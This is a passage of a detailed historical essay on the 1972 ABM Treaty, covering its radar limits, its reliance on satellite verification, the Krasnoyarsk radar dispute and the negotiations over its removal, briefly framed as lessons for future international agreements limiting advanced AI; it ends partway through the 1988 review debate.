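# The ABM Treaty compliance disputes, the 2002 US withdrawal and what they show about AI agreements

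## What did the ABM Treaty ban, and how was compliance to be checked?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from building nationwide defences against long-range nuclear missiles. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in Moscow on 26 May 1972. It entered into force on 3 October 1972 and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, has a preamble and sixteen short articles.

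Two disputes strained the ABM Treaty in the 1980s. The Soviet Union built a large radar near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty forbade one, and President Ronald Reagan's administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests that both governments had long taken it to ban. Outsiders had to infer the radar's purpose, and the tests involved technology that hardly existed when the negotiators wrote their definitions. Governments that tried to limit advanced AI by agreement would probably face similar difficulties, because they would have to infer what data centres were for and apply their definitions to new technology. The treaty's wording matters for that comparison because both disputes depended on a few phrases.

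### Why two rivals limited their own defences

The case for the treaty was that missile defences would feed an arms race. Each superpower deterred the other by being able to strike back after an attack. If one built defences, the other would add missiles until it was sure of getting through, and the first would then want more defences. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress in June 1972 that limiting defences would also weaken the incentive to keep deploying offensive missiles. New missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a separate target, made the problem worse because they let an attacker add warheads faster than missiles.

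Early work on missile defences also suggested that a determined attack could defeat them. According to the National Academies' *Nuclear Arms Control*, the American Nike-X programme of the 1960s, with its new radars and fast interceptors, still could not cope with the warheads and penetration aids its designers expected to face. The Soviet Union paraded a large interceptor in Moscow in 1964 and began to build a defence around the city. By August 1970, though, CIA analysts noted that Soviet planners had scaled it back, probably because they recognised that a determined attack could saturate or exhaust it.

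That assessment comes from the declassified papers that Burr (2001) collected and annotated in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. They show that the Nixon administration did not start from the strategic argument. In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that a ban on ABM systems was "probably not in our interest", because it would improve the Soviet ability to retaliate after an American first strike. The administration wanted its own twelve-site system, Safeguard, but met opposition in Congress. The Senate split evenly over the first funding in August 1969, and the Vice President had to break the tie. In January 1971 Kissinger's own staff estimated that, on a worst-case forecast for 1979, four Safeguard sites would save only about ten more American missiles than no defence at all. Later that year Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale" for the sites that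 protected missiles.

Kissinger's office was equally frank in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), named for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced the treaty. It wrote that Congress would not pay for the full system under any circumstances, while the Soviet Union, left alone, could have deployed a comprehensive one. The United States was therefore trading away a defence it was unlikely to get. Soviet motives are harder to document. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, inferred from a Soviet proposal of late 1971 to ban territorial defence that Moscow accepted the theory of mutual deterrence. American support for the treaty rested partly on Congress's unwillingness to fund missile defence, which a later Congress could reverse.

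### Nationwide defence and the permitted sites

Article I, the central ban, prohibited each side from deploying ABM systems "for a defense of the territory of its country", or even from providing "a base for such a defense". The State Department (1972), in the article-by-article explanation it sent to Nixon, interpreted "base" to include even radars deployed for other purposes, if they were capable enough to support a nationwide system. A country could therefore break Article I well before it had a working defence.

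Article II defines an ABM system by its purpose, "to counter strategic ballistic missiles or their elements in flight trajectory". It then lists the components, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Raymond Garthoff, the executive secretary of the American delegation, suggested those three quoted words in December 1971. He pointed out to his Soviet counterparts that a system's purpose would stay the same while its components might change. A missile, launcher or radar counted as an ABM component if its owner had built and deployed it for an ABM role, or if it was of a type "tested in an ABM mode". Components still under construction also counted.

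The treaty did not define "tested in an ABM mode". The American delegation stated its own criteria in April 1972. One was that a radar would qualify if it made measurements during the test of an ABM interceptor at the same test range. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) lists these criteria among the unilateral statements, which carry less weight than the agreed statements. The heads of both delegations initialled the agreed statements on the day the treaty was signed.

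Article III exempted two sites in each country from the ban on deployment, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Each site could have no more than 100 launchers and 100 interceptors, all within a radius of 150 kilometres. The two centres had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that the sites could not merge into a regional defence. In 1974 a Protocol cut the allowance to one site per country. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow, and the United States kept the one at its missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota, until Congress shut it down soon afterwards.

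A hundred interceptors offered little protection against the arsenals of the time. The State Department counted 1,054 American ICBM launchers and estimated about 1,618 Soviet ones, including those under construction. Even if every interceptor hit its target, a single site could have stopped fewer than one in ten of either side's land-based missiles, without counting submarine-launched missiles or the extra warheads some missiles carried.

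### Mobile systems and technologies not yet invented

Article V went further than Article III's limits on sites, because a truck-mounted launcher could leave its permitted circle overnight and a weapon in orbit has no site. Each party undertook "not to develop, test, or deploy" ABM systems or components that were sea-based, air-based, space-based or mobile land-based. The treaty allowed development and testing of fixed, land-based systems at agreed test ranges, with no more than fifteen launchers per country. Article V does not mention research.

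The negotiators found it harder to agree on lasers and other future weapons. In August 1971 Nixon instructed his delegation to seek a ban on deploying any ABM system that used devices other than interceptors, launchers and radars, and a ban on developing or testing mobile systems. His instructions allowed work on fixed, land-based lasers, which interested parts of the American government. The Soviet side at first resisted an article on future systems. Aleksandr Shchukin, one of its negotiators, objected that "prohibiting something unknown" would make the subject of the treaty uncertain. In January 1972 the Soviet delegation accepted the American position, on condition that it be set out in a joint interpretation outside the treaty's articles.

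The result was Agreed Statement D, which covers ABM systems "based on other physical principles" whose components are "capable of substituting for" interceptors, launchers or radars. If either country created such systems, "specific limitations" on them would be "subject to discussion" in the treaty's commission and to agreement by amendment. The stated aim was to ensure that both countries met their obligation not to deploy anything beyond what Article III allowed.

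The State Department explained to Nixon in 1972 that Article III banned all deployment except of interceptors, launchers and radars, so a laser that did the job of an interceptor was already illegal to deploy, even at a permitted site. Agreed Statement D described how the two countries could change that by consent. A device that could assist an ABM system but not replace one of its components remained legal. But the statement mentions only deployment, not development or testing, and in 1985 the Reagan administration based its broad interpretation of the treaty on that omission.

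### Why radars got the tightest rules

An ABM system needs radars to find incoming warheads, predict their paths and guide interceptors to them. Older radars could do this for very few targets. According to *Nike-X System*, a technical history of the successor to the American Zeus system, each Zeus target-tracking radar could follow one target at a time, so defending against more warheads meant adding more pairs of radars. A phased-array radar steers its beam electronically, without turning the antenna, and can follow many objects at once. Defence against a large attack became conceivable only with radars of this kind.

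Large radars are also hard to hide. The engineering history *Missile Site Radar* records that the building for the American Missile Site Radar at Grand Forks was 230 feet square and 123 feet high, with outer walls four feet thick. Testing of the radar and its software began there in 1973, and the system became operational only in April 1975. A country could make interceptors in a factory and store them in a warehouse. But if it planned a breakout, meaning a rapid move from apparent compliance to a forbidden defence, it would have to start with the large radars, and satellites would probably detect the construction years before the defence could work. Limits on radars therefore gave the other side time to respond.

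The treaty could not ban large radars completely, because both countries relied on them to warn of a nuclear attack. But a radar that detects warheads at great distances has some of the abilities that a missile defence needs. In 1970 the American delegation said that the Soviet early-warning radars known in the West as Hen House had "a significant ABM potential". Shortly before the Moscow summit, a National Security Council staff paper said the radar limits were meant to prevent a "clandestine ABM potential".

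The first paragraph of Article VI forbade giving non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, or testing them in an ABM mode. The main worry was air-defence missiles. The second paragraph allowed each party to build new early-warning radars only "at locations along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". An outward-facing radar on the border can detect an attack, but it cannot track warheads over the country's interior, where interceptors would have to meet them to protect inland cities and missile fields. The second paragraph also ruled out new early-warning radars on allies' territory, though existing radars could stay.

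### The three-million threshold

Article VI left a gap because a country could build a powerful phased-array radar in its interior and call it an air-traffic radar. In Agreed Statement F, the parties closed most of that gap by agreeing not to deploy phased-array radars with a "potential" of more than three million, apart from listed exceptions.

Potential is the radar's mean emitted power in watts multiplied by the area of its antenna in square metres. Both quantities matter for searching the sky, since more power produces stronger echoes and a larger antenna collects more of them. Take a radar that emits 50,000 watts on average from an antenna of 100 square metres:

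50,000 W × 100 m² = 5,000,000 W·m²

This is above the limit. At 25,000 watts, the same antenna gives 2.5 million, which Agreed Statement F does not restrict. A weak transmitter can still exceed the limit if its antenna is large. With an antenna of 400 square metres, any power over 7,500 watts is too much.

The three-million figure was the value that the two sides agreed to assign to the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two large American radars at Grand Forks. In May 1972 the Soviet negotiators tried to raise the ceiling to 50 million, which would have allowed the 5-million radar in the example, but they gave way just before the summit. The threshold distinguished the radars that mattered from the rest well enough that American officials later wanted to copy it. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of early 1987 records Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty,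 discussing similar thresholds for lasers and other new devices.

Some radars above the threshold were still allowed. Agreed Statement F exempted those that Articles III, IV and VI permitted, radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space", and radars that served as "national technical means of verification", that is, for checking the other side's compliance. Whether the treaty allowed the 5-million radar therefore depended on its purpose and, in some cases, its location.

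| Use and location of a phased-array radar with a potential of 5 million | Status |
|---|---|
| ABM radar in a permitted complex around the capital | Allowed |
| ABM radar for development work at an agreed test range | Allowed |
| Early warning, on the periphery and facing outward | Allowed |
| Early warning, in the interior or facing inward | Banned |
| Air defence or air-traffic control | Banned |
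| Tracking objects in outer space, at any location | Exempt |
| Monitoring the other side's compliance, at any location | Exempt |

Satellite photographs could show a radar's position, the size of its face and the direction it pointed, but not its purpose, and a radar that can track satellites can often track warheads too. Agreed Statement F gave no technical test for a space-tracking radar and required no advance declaration. An illegal inland early-warning radar might therefore look much like an exempt inland space-tracking radar. The Soviet government relied on this exemption to defend the Krasnoyarsk radar.

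The exemption may not have been absolute. The State Department read Article I as banning any radar that could provide a base for a nationwide defence, even if it was deployed for some other purpose. Compliance would then depend on a radar's capability, which is easier to estimate from outside than its purpose. But the treaty sets no numerical threshold for how much capability amounts to a base.

### Satellites and a commission, without inspectors

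The treaty gave neither side the right to inspect the other's territory. Kissinger's office noted that the Soviet Union had refused on-site inspection in the same talks, when the two sides discussed limits on multiple warheads. Article XII relied instead on "national technical means of verification", the treaty's term for each country's own satellites and other remote sensors. It barred each side from interfering with the other's sensors and from using "deliberate concealment measures" that would impede them. However, neither country had to change its current construction or assembly practices, so work that had always been done under a roof could continue there.

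This choice shaped what the treaty could usefully ban. Remote sensors are good at counting launchers, measuring antennas and watching missile tests in flight, but they detect very little of what happens inside a laboratory. So most of the firm limits apply to things that a satellite can photograph or a tracking station can follow. The obvious exception is limits that depend on what a system is for.

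Article XIII provided for a Standing Consultative Commission to handle questions the sensors could not settle, and the two governments established it by a memorandum of 21 December 1972. Its first task was to consider questions of compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". The State Department told Nixon that one side would raise a question based on its satellite data, and the other could supply information to clear it up. The commission would also agree on procedures for dismantling forbidden systems, discuss interference with sensors and consider proposals to strengthen the treaty.

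The Standing Consultative Commission, where the two parties discussed compliance questions, had no power to rule on them. Its only members were the parties themselves, with no neutral chair or outside judge, and the treaty set no deadline for an answer. Each party provided information "on a voluntary basis", and only what it considered necessary. This design suited honest misunderstandings, in which the accused side had something to gain from explaining itself, but the commission could offer only more discussion if a government chose to stall.

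### How the parties could change the treaty, or leave it

The negotiators expected technology to change, so Article XIV let either party propose amendments and required a joint review every five years. At the first review, in 1977, both sides agreed that the treaty had worked and needed no amendment. Amendments had to be ratified, which in the United States required the Senate's approval. The State Department also expected the commission to consider agreed interpretations after the treaty entered into force. The department distinguished this simpler process from amendment, but the treaty did not define the boundary between them.

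Article XV made the treaty's duration unlimited but let either party withdraw "if it decides that extraordinary events related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The withdrawing party had to give six months' notice and state what those events were. Because the article said "if it decides", that party judged for itself whether the events were extraordinary enough, and neither the other party nor the commission had any say.

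On 9 May 1972, before the treaty was signed, Smith told the Soviet delegation that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could jeopardise the supreme interests of the United States. If it did, he said, the United States would have a basis for withdrawal. Kissinger's office saw the right to withdraw as one of the treaty's advantages, because the United States could leave if the Soviet threat grew and would have gained time to develop a better defence.

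The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which is short compared with the years it takes to build a large radar. The limits on radars and mobile systems lengthened the warning, because a country that had kept to them until it gave notice would still be years away from a nationwide defence when the notice ran out.

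## What was the Krasnoyarsk radar, and why did it break the treaty?

In July 1983 American intelligence analysts found a large, half-built phased-array radar in satellite photographs of central Siberia. It stood near Abalakovo, a small town north of the city of Krasnoyarsk, about 740 kilometres from the nearest Soviet border. It appears in American intelligence files as the Abalakovo radar and in Soviet plans as Yeniseysk, after another nearby town, but it became famous as the Krasnoyarsk radar.

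*Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) gives the fullest early description of the radar. It was a secret report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, which analysed satellite images for the American government. The radar had two buildings 840 metres apart, one to transmit and one to receive. The transmitting antenna was 45 metres long and 37 metres high, and the analysts expected the receiving antenna to be 86 metres high. They estimated that the radar was 760 kilometres from the border, slightly farther than other American estimates.

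The radar's field of view was centred 40 degrees east of north, across eastern Siberia and towards Alaska. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) gives radars of this type a field about 110 degrees wide. The Krasnoyarsk radar would therefore have covered the arc from a little west of north to a little south of east. The nearest border, with Mongolia, lay behind it.

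The analysts compared the site with similar radars and estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years earlier, around the beginning of 1981. American satellites had missed the first stages. But the analysts did not expect the exterior to be finished before 1986, and another American estimate was that the radar would start operating in 1988, so even this late discovery gave about five years' notice.

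### Applying Article VI

Article VI(b) allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's periphery and facing outward, so a new radar that failed either condition broke the treaty. The Krasnoyarsk radar was new, since construction began about eight years after the treaty entered into force. It was not on the periphery. The treaty set no distance in kilometres, so there could have been an argument about a radar 100 or 200 kilometres inland, but hardly about one 740 kilometres inland. It did not face outward either, because a large part of the Soviet Union lay between the antenna and the Pacific.

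That left its purpose, since Article VI(b) applied only to radars for early warning. Calling the radar something else would not have helped much, though. Agreed Statement F banned any phased-array radar with a potential above three million unless it fell under an exemption, and this radar was far above the limit. Podvig lists the transmitting antenna of the type as 30 by 40 metres, slightly smaller than the American measurement. With that area, the power needed to reach the threshold is

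3,000,000 W·m² ÷ 1,200 m² = 2,500 W

which is tiny for a radar meant to detect warheads thousands of kilometres away. Nor could the Soviet government call it a permitted ABM radar. Robert Gates, then deputy director of the CIA, pointed out in a speech of November 1986 that it was not within 150 kilometres of Moscow either. The radar was legal only if its purpose was to track objects in space or to monitor the other side's compliance.

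Article VI's limits on such radars were meant to give each side warning time, which it would lose if a violation began only when the other side switched a radar on. A defender of the Krasnoyarsk radar might still have argued that it complied, because Article VI forbade each side to "deploy" such radars and this one never operated. The Reagan administration called the radar "almost certainly" a violation in January 1984 and a definite one in February 1985. The CIA agreed, and so did many experts who opposed the administration's arms control policy, according to Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*.

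### Was it a space-tracking radar?

The Soviet government claimed both exemptions. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation* (Gertz, 1985) quoted a leaked American report on the first exchange in the Standing Consultative Commission, the confidential body for compliance questions. General Richard Ellis, the American commissioner, asked the Soviet Union to stop construction. His counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, called the charge "groundless" and said the radar would track the flights and landings of Soviet crewed spacecraft and help verify that both countries kept their obligations in outer space.

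Ellis answered that the radar was in the wrong place for this because, facing north-east from that site, it could not observe the spacecraft as they took off, entered orbit or landed. He also said it would not help check American compliance with any agreement. These replies come from the American account of a confidential meeting, but anyone with a map could check the geography behind them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Krasnoyarsk radar*, a 1985 newspaper analysis, likewise found the orientation ideal for early warning and not very useful for tracking satellites.

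The radar's design gave better evidence of its purpose. A phased-array antenna cannot turn, so its tilt determines which part of the sky it can search. The National Photographic Interpretation Center compared the Krasnoyarsk radar with other Soviet radars whose purposes it thought it knew.

| Soviet radars | Backward tilt of the antenna | Assessed job |
|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk, Pechora, Lyaki, Sary-Shagan | 20° | Early warning |
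| Hen House, early-warning version | 20° | Early warning |
| Hen House, satellite-tracking version | 20°, 40°, 60° and 80° in combination | Tracking satellites |
| Dog House and Cat House, near Moscow | 25° | ABM battle management |
| Pushkino, near Moscow | 30°, on four faces | Guiding ABM interceptors |

The Krasnoyarsk radar had one transmitting face and one receiving face, both set at 20 degrees. An antenna at that angle can follow warheads from the horizon up to about 65 degrees above it, which suits a radar waiting for an attack. The satellite-tracking stations needed several antennas at steeper angles to follow an object across the whole sky. The Krasnoyarsk radar also closely matched the radars at Sary-Shagan and Pechora in size and layout, and according to Ellis, the Soviet side had identified similar radars as early-warning radars.

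The tilt alone does not settle whether the radar was for early warning or space tracking, because the satellite-tracking stations also had a 20-degree antenna. Soviet engineers had also never fully separated the two functions. Podvig records that the first Soviet early-warning radars were modified space-surveillance radars, and that the 1972 Soviet plan for an integrated warning system also required all its radars to track objects in orbit. So the Soviet explanation was probably partly true, since the finished radar would have tracked satellites passing through its field. But if that were enough to qualify as a space-tracking radar, every early-warning radar would qualify, and Article VI(b) would restrict nothing. The exemption makes sense only if it depends on a radar's main purpose.

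The radar's location showed that its main purpose was early warning. Other Soviet radars, either older or under construction, covered almost every approach to the country except the north-east. The 1986 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, an annual US Department of Defense booklet, counted six new Soviet radars and described five as duplicating or supplementing older coverage and the one near Krasnoyarsk as closing the last gap. A space-tracking radar could have been built almost anywhere, so it would have been a strange coincidence for this one to fill that gap.

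Soviet and Russian evidence that emerged later supports this conclusion. Podvig found that the Soviet government approved the radar at Yeniseysk in September 1979 as part of a programme to modernise the early-warning network. On 24 December 1986, Vitaly Katayev, an arms specialist on the staff of the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote an internal reference note in response to Gates's speech. He conceded that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b), because its antenna faced inward to cover the north-eastern missile threat (translation by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington). He mentioned space tracking only as the explanation that officials had repeatedly given the Americans.

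After the treaty ended, Russia filled the gap with a new early-warning radar near Yeniseysk, in the same district. The radar entered service in December 2017.

### Why the Soviet Union built it inland

An early-warning radar on Siberia's north-eastern coast would have been legal and militarily better. Gertz reports an American calculation that a radar on the north-eastern border would have given six more minutes of warning, which is a lot when a missile's whole flight lasts about half an hour or less. According to Gertz, the leaked report ruled out early warning as the radar's purpose because of those lost minutes. Yet the same report also found that the radar filled an obvious gap in early-warning coverage. The lost minutes and the filled gap are compatible if the Soviet government gave up some warning time to get something else, and that seems to be what happened.

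Building inland gave the Soviet Union a cheaper and easier site. American intelligence officials had guessed this by the spring of 1985, when they told Kaplan (1985), in *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach*, that a radar near the coast would have stood on frozen tundra, where it would have been very difficult to maintain and supply. The CIA set out the argument in a classified paper, *The Krasnoyarsk Radar* (1986). According to Hoffman (2010), in *The Glasnost tours*, the paper concluded that the radar was meant to complete the early-warning system and that its builders had put it near transport links to save money. Hoffman, who worked from Katayev's papers, judges that the CIA was right. The agency declassified the paper only in 2000, so the public argument went on without it for fourteen years.

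A legal solution might also have required more than one radar. The Los Angeles Times editorial *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* (September 1987) noted that two smaller stations elsewhere could have done the same work without breaking the treaty. The inland site probably had a geometric advantage. A radar's field of view widens with distance, so an antenna far from the coast can watch a longer stretch of it than the same antenna on the shore.

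*Stopping Missiles in the Air*, a 2022 article on the Ukrainian business site Mind, gives the most specific account of how the site was chosen. According to Mind, Soviet planners considered sites near Norilsk and Yakutsk that would have complied with the treaty, but rejected them after struggling to build the first radar of this family in the Arctic at Pechora. Building on permafrost cost about three times as much. The radar also needed as much electricity as a city of 100,000 people, which hydroelectric stations on the Yenisei could supply. The General Staff of the armed forces then approved the southern site. Mind puts the cost of construction there at 203.6 million roubles, not counting equipment. If that figure and the threefold difference are both right, building in the north would have cost roughly 400 million roubles more.

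Those details need confirmation. The article cites no documents for the siting decision, and it makes clear mistakes elsewhere, such as dating the American withdrawal from the treaty to Clinton's presidency. But its general account fits the CIA's analysis, which rested on different evidence. Podvig adds that the Pechora radar began operating five years late, although so did its twin in Azerbaijan, where permafrost was not the problem.

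It is harder to establish whether the people who chose the site knew it was illegal. Katayev's note proves that an official close to the leadership knew in December 1986, while Soviet diplomats were still defending the space-tracking story. But the note was written seven years after the government approved the radar, so it cannot show what anyone believed in 1979. If Mind is right that planners considered and rejected legal sites, they broke the rule knowingly. The rule was short and clear, and the Soviet Union was building its other new warning radars on its periphery, facing outward. Ignorance is therefore unlikely, though the available documents do not rule it out.

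The military need for the radar was not urgent, either, and the Soviet government accepted a clear treaty violation for a modest improvement in warning. Podvig notes that the only American missiles that could exploit the north-eastern gap were the Trident C-4s on submarines in the Pacific. They were not accurate enough to destroy hardened targets such as missile silos, so they were an unlikely choice for a surprise first strike. The Soviet Union never completed the radar, and Podvig does not think the remaining gap put its forces at serious risk.

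### Could it have run a missile defence?

Under Article VI(b), a weak early-warning radar in central Siberia would have been just as illegal as a powerful one. But people in Washington soon confused the legal question with the military question of whether the Krasnoyarsk radar could serve as the battle-management radar of a nationwide defence, tracking incoming warheads accurately enough to direct interceptors at them.

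The operating frequency is the most useful technical clue. Podvig gives the wavelength as 1.5 to 2 metres. Radio waves travel at 300 million metres per second, so the lower end of the frequency range is

300,000,000 m/s ÷ 2 m = 150,000,000 Hz, or 150 MHz

The Dog House and Cat House radars of the Moscow ABM system used wavelengths of about 0.1 metres (3,000 MHz). The newer Moscow radar at Pushkino used even shorter wavelengths.

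Long waves are good for searching large volumes of space, but they blur the position of what they find. As a rule of thumb, a radar beam spreads at an angle, in radians, equal to the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Podvig lists the receiving antenna of the Krasnoyarsk type as 80 metres wide, and the one at Pushkino as 16 metres wide with a wavelength of about a centimetre. At a distance of 1,000 kilometres their beams would be roughly this wide:

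Krasnoyarsk: (2 ÷ 80) × 1,000 km = 25 km

Pushkino: (0.01 ÷ 16) × 1,000 km ≈ 0.6 km

A radar can locate a target more precisely than the width of its beam by comparing the strength of echoes as the beam moves. Even so, the Krasnoyarsk radar's starting precision would have been about forty times worse. It could have detected incoming warheads and roughly where they were heading, but another radar would have had to guide the interceptors.

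The second weakness of a low frequency was its vulnerability to blackout. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere strips electrons from the air, and the resulting cloud absorbs and bends radio waves, long ones far more than short ones. A missile defence radar must work while warheads are exploding, some perhaps set off on purpose to blind it. Blackout matters much less for early warning, because the radar has done most of its job once it has reported the attack.

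Kaplan described a classified 1984 CIA report that reached a similar conclusion. By his summary, the CIA found that the radar was not an ABM radar because it worked at a vulnerable frequency, pointed the wrong way to track American ICBMs, and had one face where other Soviet ABM radars had four. But Gates told Congress, in a written answer that Gordon reported in January 1986, that some analysts considered radars of this kind "less suitable" for battle management than others did. He added that they were large, fixed and "potentially quite vulnerable", so a defence that depended on a few of them might not be worth having.

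In September 1987 a group of Americans visited the radar. Yevgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist who was campaigning against military secrecy, had got permission to take them there. The group included three members of Congress, several of their staff, journalists, and Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. Hoffman writes that they took more than a thousand photographs and an hour of video, and that nobody tried to stop them.

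They found two unfinished buildings, years away from operation. The construction was poor, and nothing protected the site against the blast or electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Most floors had ordinary windows, and the site was to draw its power from outside. Anthony Battista, a technical expert in the party, concluded that it would be an early-warning radar, though not a very good one, if it were switched on.

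The radar's frequency is stronger evidence than the state of its buildings. The Soviet hosts chose to open the site, and they could have bricked up windows or installed generators later. The frequency would have been much harder to change. The elements of a phased array normally stand about half a wavelength apart, so a design for two-metre waves is built into the face of the antenna. Turning the radar into a precise battle-management radar would have meant replacing its main parts.

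### The Reagan administration's reading

The administration's more alarmed officials made a different argument, which held even if the radar could not guide interceptors by itself. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, called such radars the "foundation" for any territorial defence. On this view, the Soviet Union was building the part of a defence that took longest first, under the label of early warning, and could later add interceptors and smaller guidance radars quickly. Article I's ban on a "base" was meant to prevent that kind of breakout.

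Gates (1986) gave the fullest public version of the argument in his speech *The Soviets and SDI*. He counted nine new large radars, including Krasnoyarsk, and linked them to other Soviet work. The Soviet Union was developing ABM equipment that it could apparently set up at a new site in months, whereas the silos around Moscow took years. He estimated that rapid deployment could protect key targets by the early 1990s. He said these activities together suggested that the Soviet Union "may be preparing" a nationwide defence. He did not mention the radars' vulnerability, which he had described to Congress.

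Lawrence Gershwin, the CIA's national intelligence officer for strategic programmes, explained that the Krasnoyarsk radar could pass its tracking data to other radars, which would direct the interceptors. That is technically plausible even for a radar with a wide beam, since a guidance radar can find a target much more easily with advance data on where to search. Gershwin cautioned that this possibility did not show that the Soviet Union intended to build such a defence.

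Others pointed to the location. Robert Jastrow, an American space scientist quoted by Gertz, observed that the radar stood far from the border and fairly close to a large field of Soviet ICBMs, and called its function "unmistakable". His argument has some support, because American missiles aimed at central Siberia would have come over the Arctic and arrived from a little east of north, inside the radar's field of view. The CIA's reported remark that the radar pointed the wrong way therefore holds better for attacks on Moscow and the western Soviet Union than for attacks on the Siberian missile fields. But the gap in early-warning coverage explains the radar's position and direction at least as well. It also explains features, such as the frequency and the unprotected buildings, that make little sense in a radar built for use in battle.

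The larger difficulty is that the breakout argument was about the whole network, and eight of its nine radars stood on the periphery and faced outward. If radars of this type formed a base for a national defence, most of that base was legal under Article VI, and demolishing the Krasnoyarsk radar would have removed only a ninth of it. *Response to Senator Helms' Soviet ABM Compliance Questions* (Staples, 1987), circulated that August, contains the administration's draft replies to Jesse Helms, a Republican senator who had described all nine as battle-management radars. The draft, from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, repeated the official concern that the Soviet Union might be preparing a nationwide defence. But it said the government had not determined that all such radars were for battle management, and it treated the other eight as legal if they were for early warning.

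A classified passage in the same draft judged a widespread Soviet ABM deployment in the late 1980s or early 1990s unlikely, with a chance of roughly 10 per cent. It also estimated that a new ABM radar facility would take at least three to five years to build and bring into operation. A 10 per cent chance of losing the treaty's central protection still justified close attention, but this assessment was much less alarming than the one Gates had given the public nine months earlier.

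## Why did the Krasnoyarsk dispute take six years to settle?

The United States first raised the Krasnoyarsk radar with the Soviet Union in July 1983, the month American analysts found it, but Moscow did not agree to demolish it unconditionally until September 1989. The dispute lasted because Soviet negotiators wanted something in return for giving up a large and expensive building, while the Reagan administration refused to reward the Soviet Union for obeying a treaty it had already signed. Soviet demands shrank over four years, though not steadily. Doubt about whether the radar violated the treaty cannot explain most of the delay, since Vitaly Katayev of the Central Committee staff had conceded the violation in an internal note by the end of 1986.

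| Date | Soviet offer | What the Soviet Union wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | A halt to two new American radars in Greenland and England |
| October 1987 | Suspend construction for a year | Time to bargain |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar | American adherence to the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
| August 1988 (informal hint) | Destroy the radar | A joint statement of satisfaction with the treaty |
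| September 1988 | Convert the radar into an international space centre | To keep part of the radar |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar completely | No conditions |

### Complaints and a proposed trade, 1983–1985

According to the leaked report that Gertz quoted, American negotiators at the 1983 talks in the Standing Consultative Commission hoped not only to halt construction but also to prevent large radars that did not count as ABM radars from becoming the base for a nationwide defence. The Soviet Union wanted to finish its radar, and its story that the radar was for space tracking let it keep building without asking for anything. William Graham, Reagan's science adviser, said that by July 1988 the United States had raised the radar in the commission eight times.

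In 1984 the administration found that the radar was "almost certainly" a violation (Reagan Library, 1984). By February 1985 it had dropped the "almost certainly", but it had not settled on a response. In March 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, Pentagon officials wanted the United States to commit "offsetting violations". The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted old charges cleared up before any new agreement, and the State Department wanted clearer wording in future treaties. The arms control agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, said that Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. The commission was the only body the treaty provided for discussing the dispute, but Richard Perle at the Pentagon thought it was the wrong place, because it dealt with ambiguities and "the problem is violations".

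In October 1985 the Soviet Union offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States stopped work on its new radar at Thule in Greenland and dropped its plans for another at Fylingdales in England. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *U.S.-Soviet Radar Race Could Stall Arms Control* and Fairhall's Guardian review *Reagan's brolly; Gorbachev's Galoshes* describe much the same offer. Moscow claimed that the two Western radars also broke the treaty. Washington held that the treaty allowed it to modernise existing stations, so accepting the trade would have meant equating legal radars with an illegal one. The offer would also have left the unfinished Soviet buildings standing.

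### A freeze and a private fallback

On 23 October 1987, seven weeks after the American visit to the site, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev told Secretary of State George Shultz that construction would stop for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only dismantlement. The Americans worried that a freeze would preserve what the Soviet Union had already built, allowing builders to resume at any time with much of the work done.

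A month later six senior Soviet officials signed a paper on how to handle the dispute. They included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov. *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty*, in the National Security Archive's translation, did not argue that the radar was legal. It recommended pressing again for a trade in which both countries would mothball their disputed radars. The Soviet Union would extend the freeze beyond a year if the Americans took similar steps in Britain and agreed to talks about their own radars. "As a measure of last resort", it could dismantle the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

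By November 1987 the Soviet officials in charge, including the defence minister, were willing to consider giving up the radar to preserve the treaty. But they wanted something in return, and they mentioned giving up only the radar's equipment, not its buildings.

The freeze also made delay less harmful to both governments. In July 1988 the CIA estimated that the radar was three to four years from operation, and the builders had not repaired damage from the previous year's weather. While the freeze lasted, the United States was not losing any more of the warning time that the radar limits were meant to protect.

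### The threat to declare a "material breach"

The treaty required a review by 2 October 1988, and the American debate over how to respond to the radar peaked that summer. At the Moscow summit in May, the administration had ruled out any strategic arms agreement until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. This put at risk the planned Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) treaty, which would cut long-range nuclear weapons. On 28 June, twenty senators urged Reagan to go further and declare the radar a "material breach" at the review. Their letter overstated his 1984 finding by saying he had found a "clear violation".

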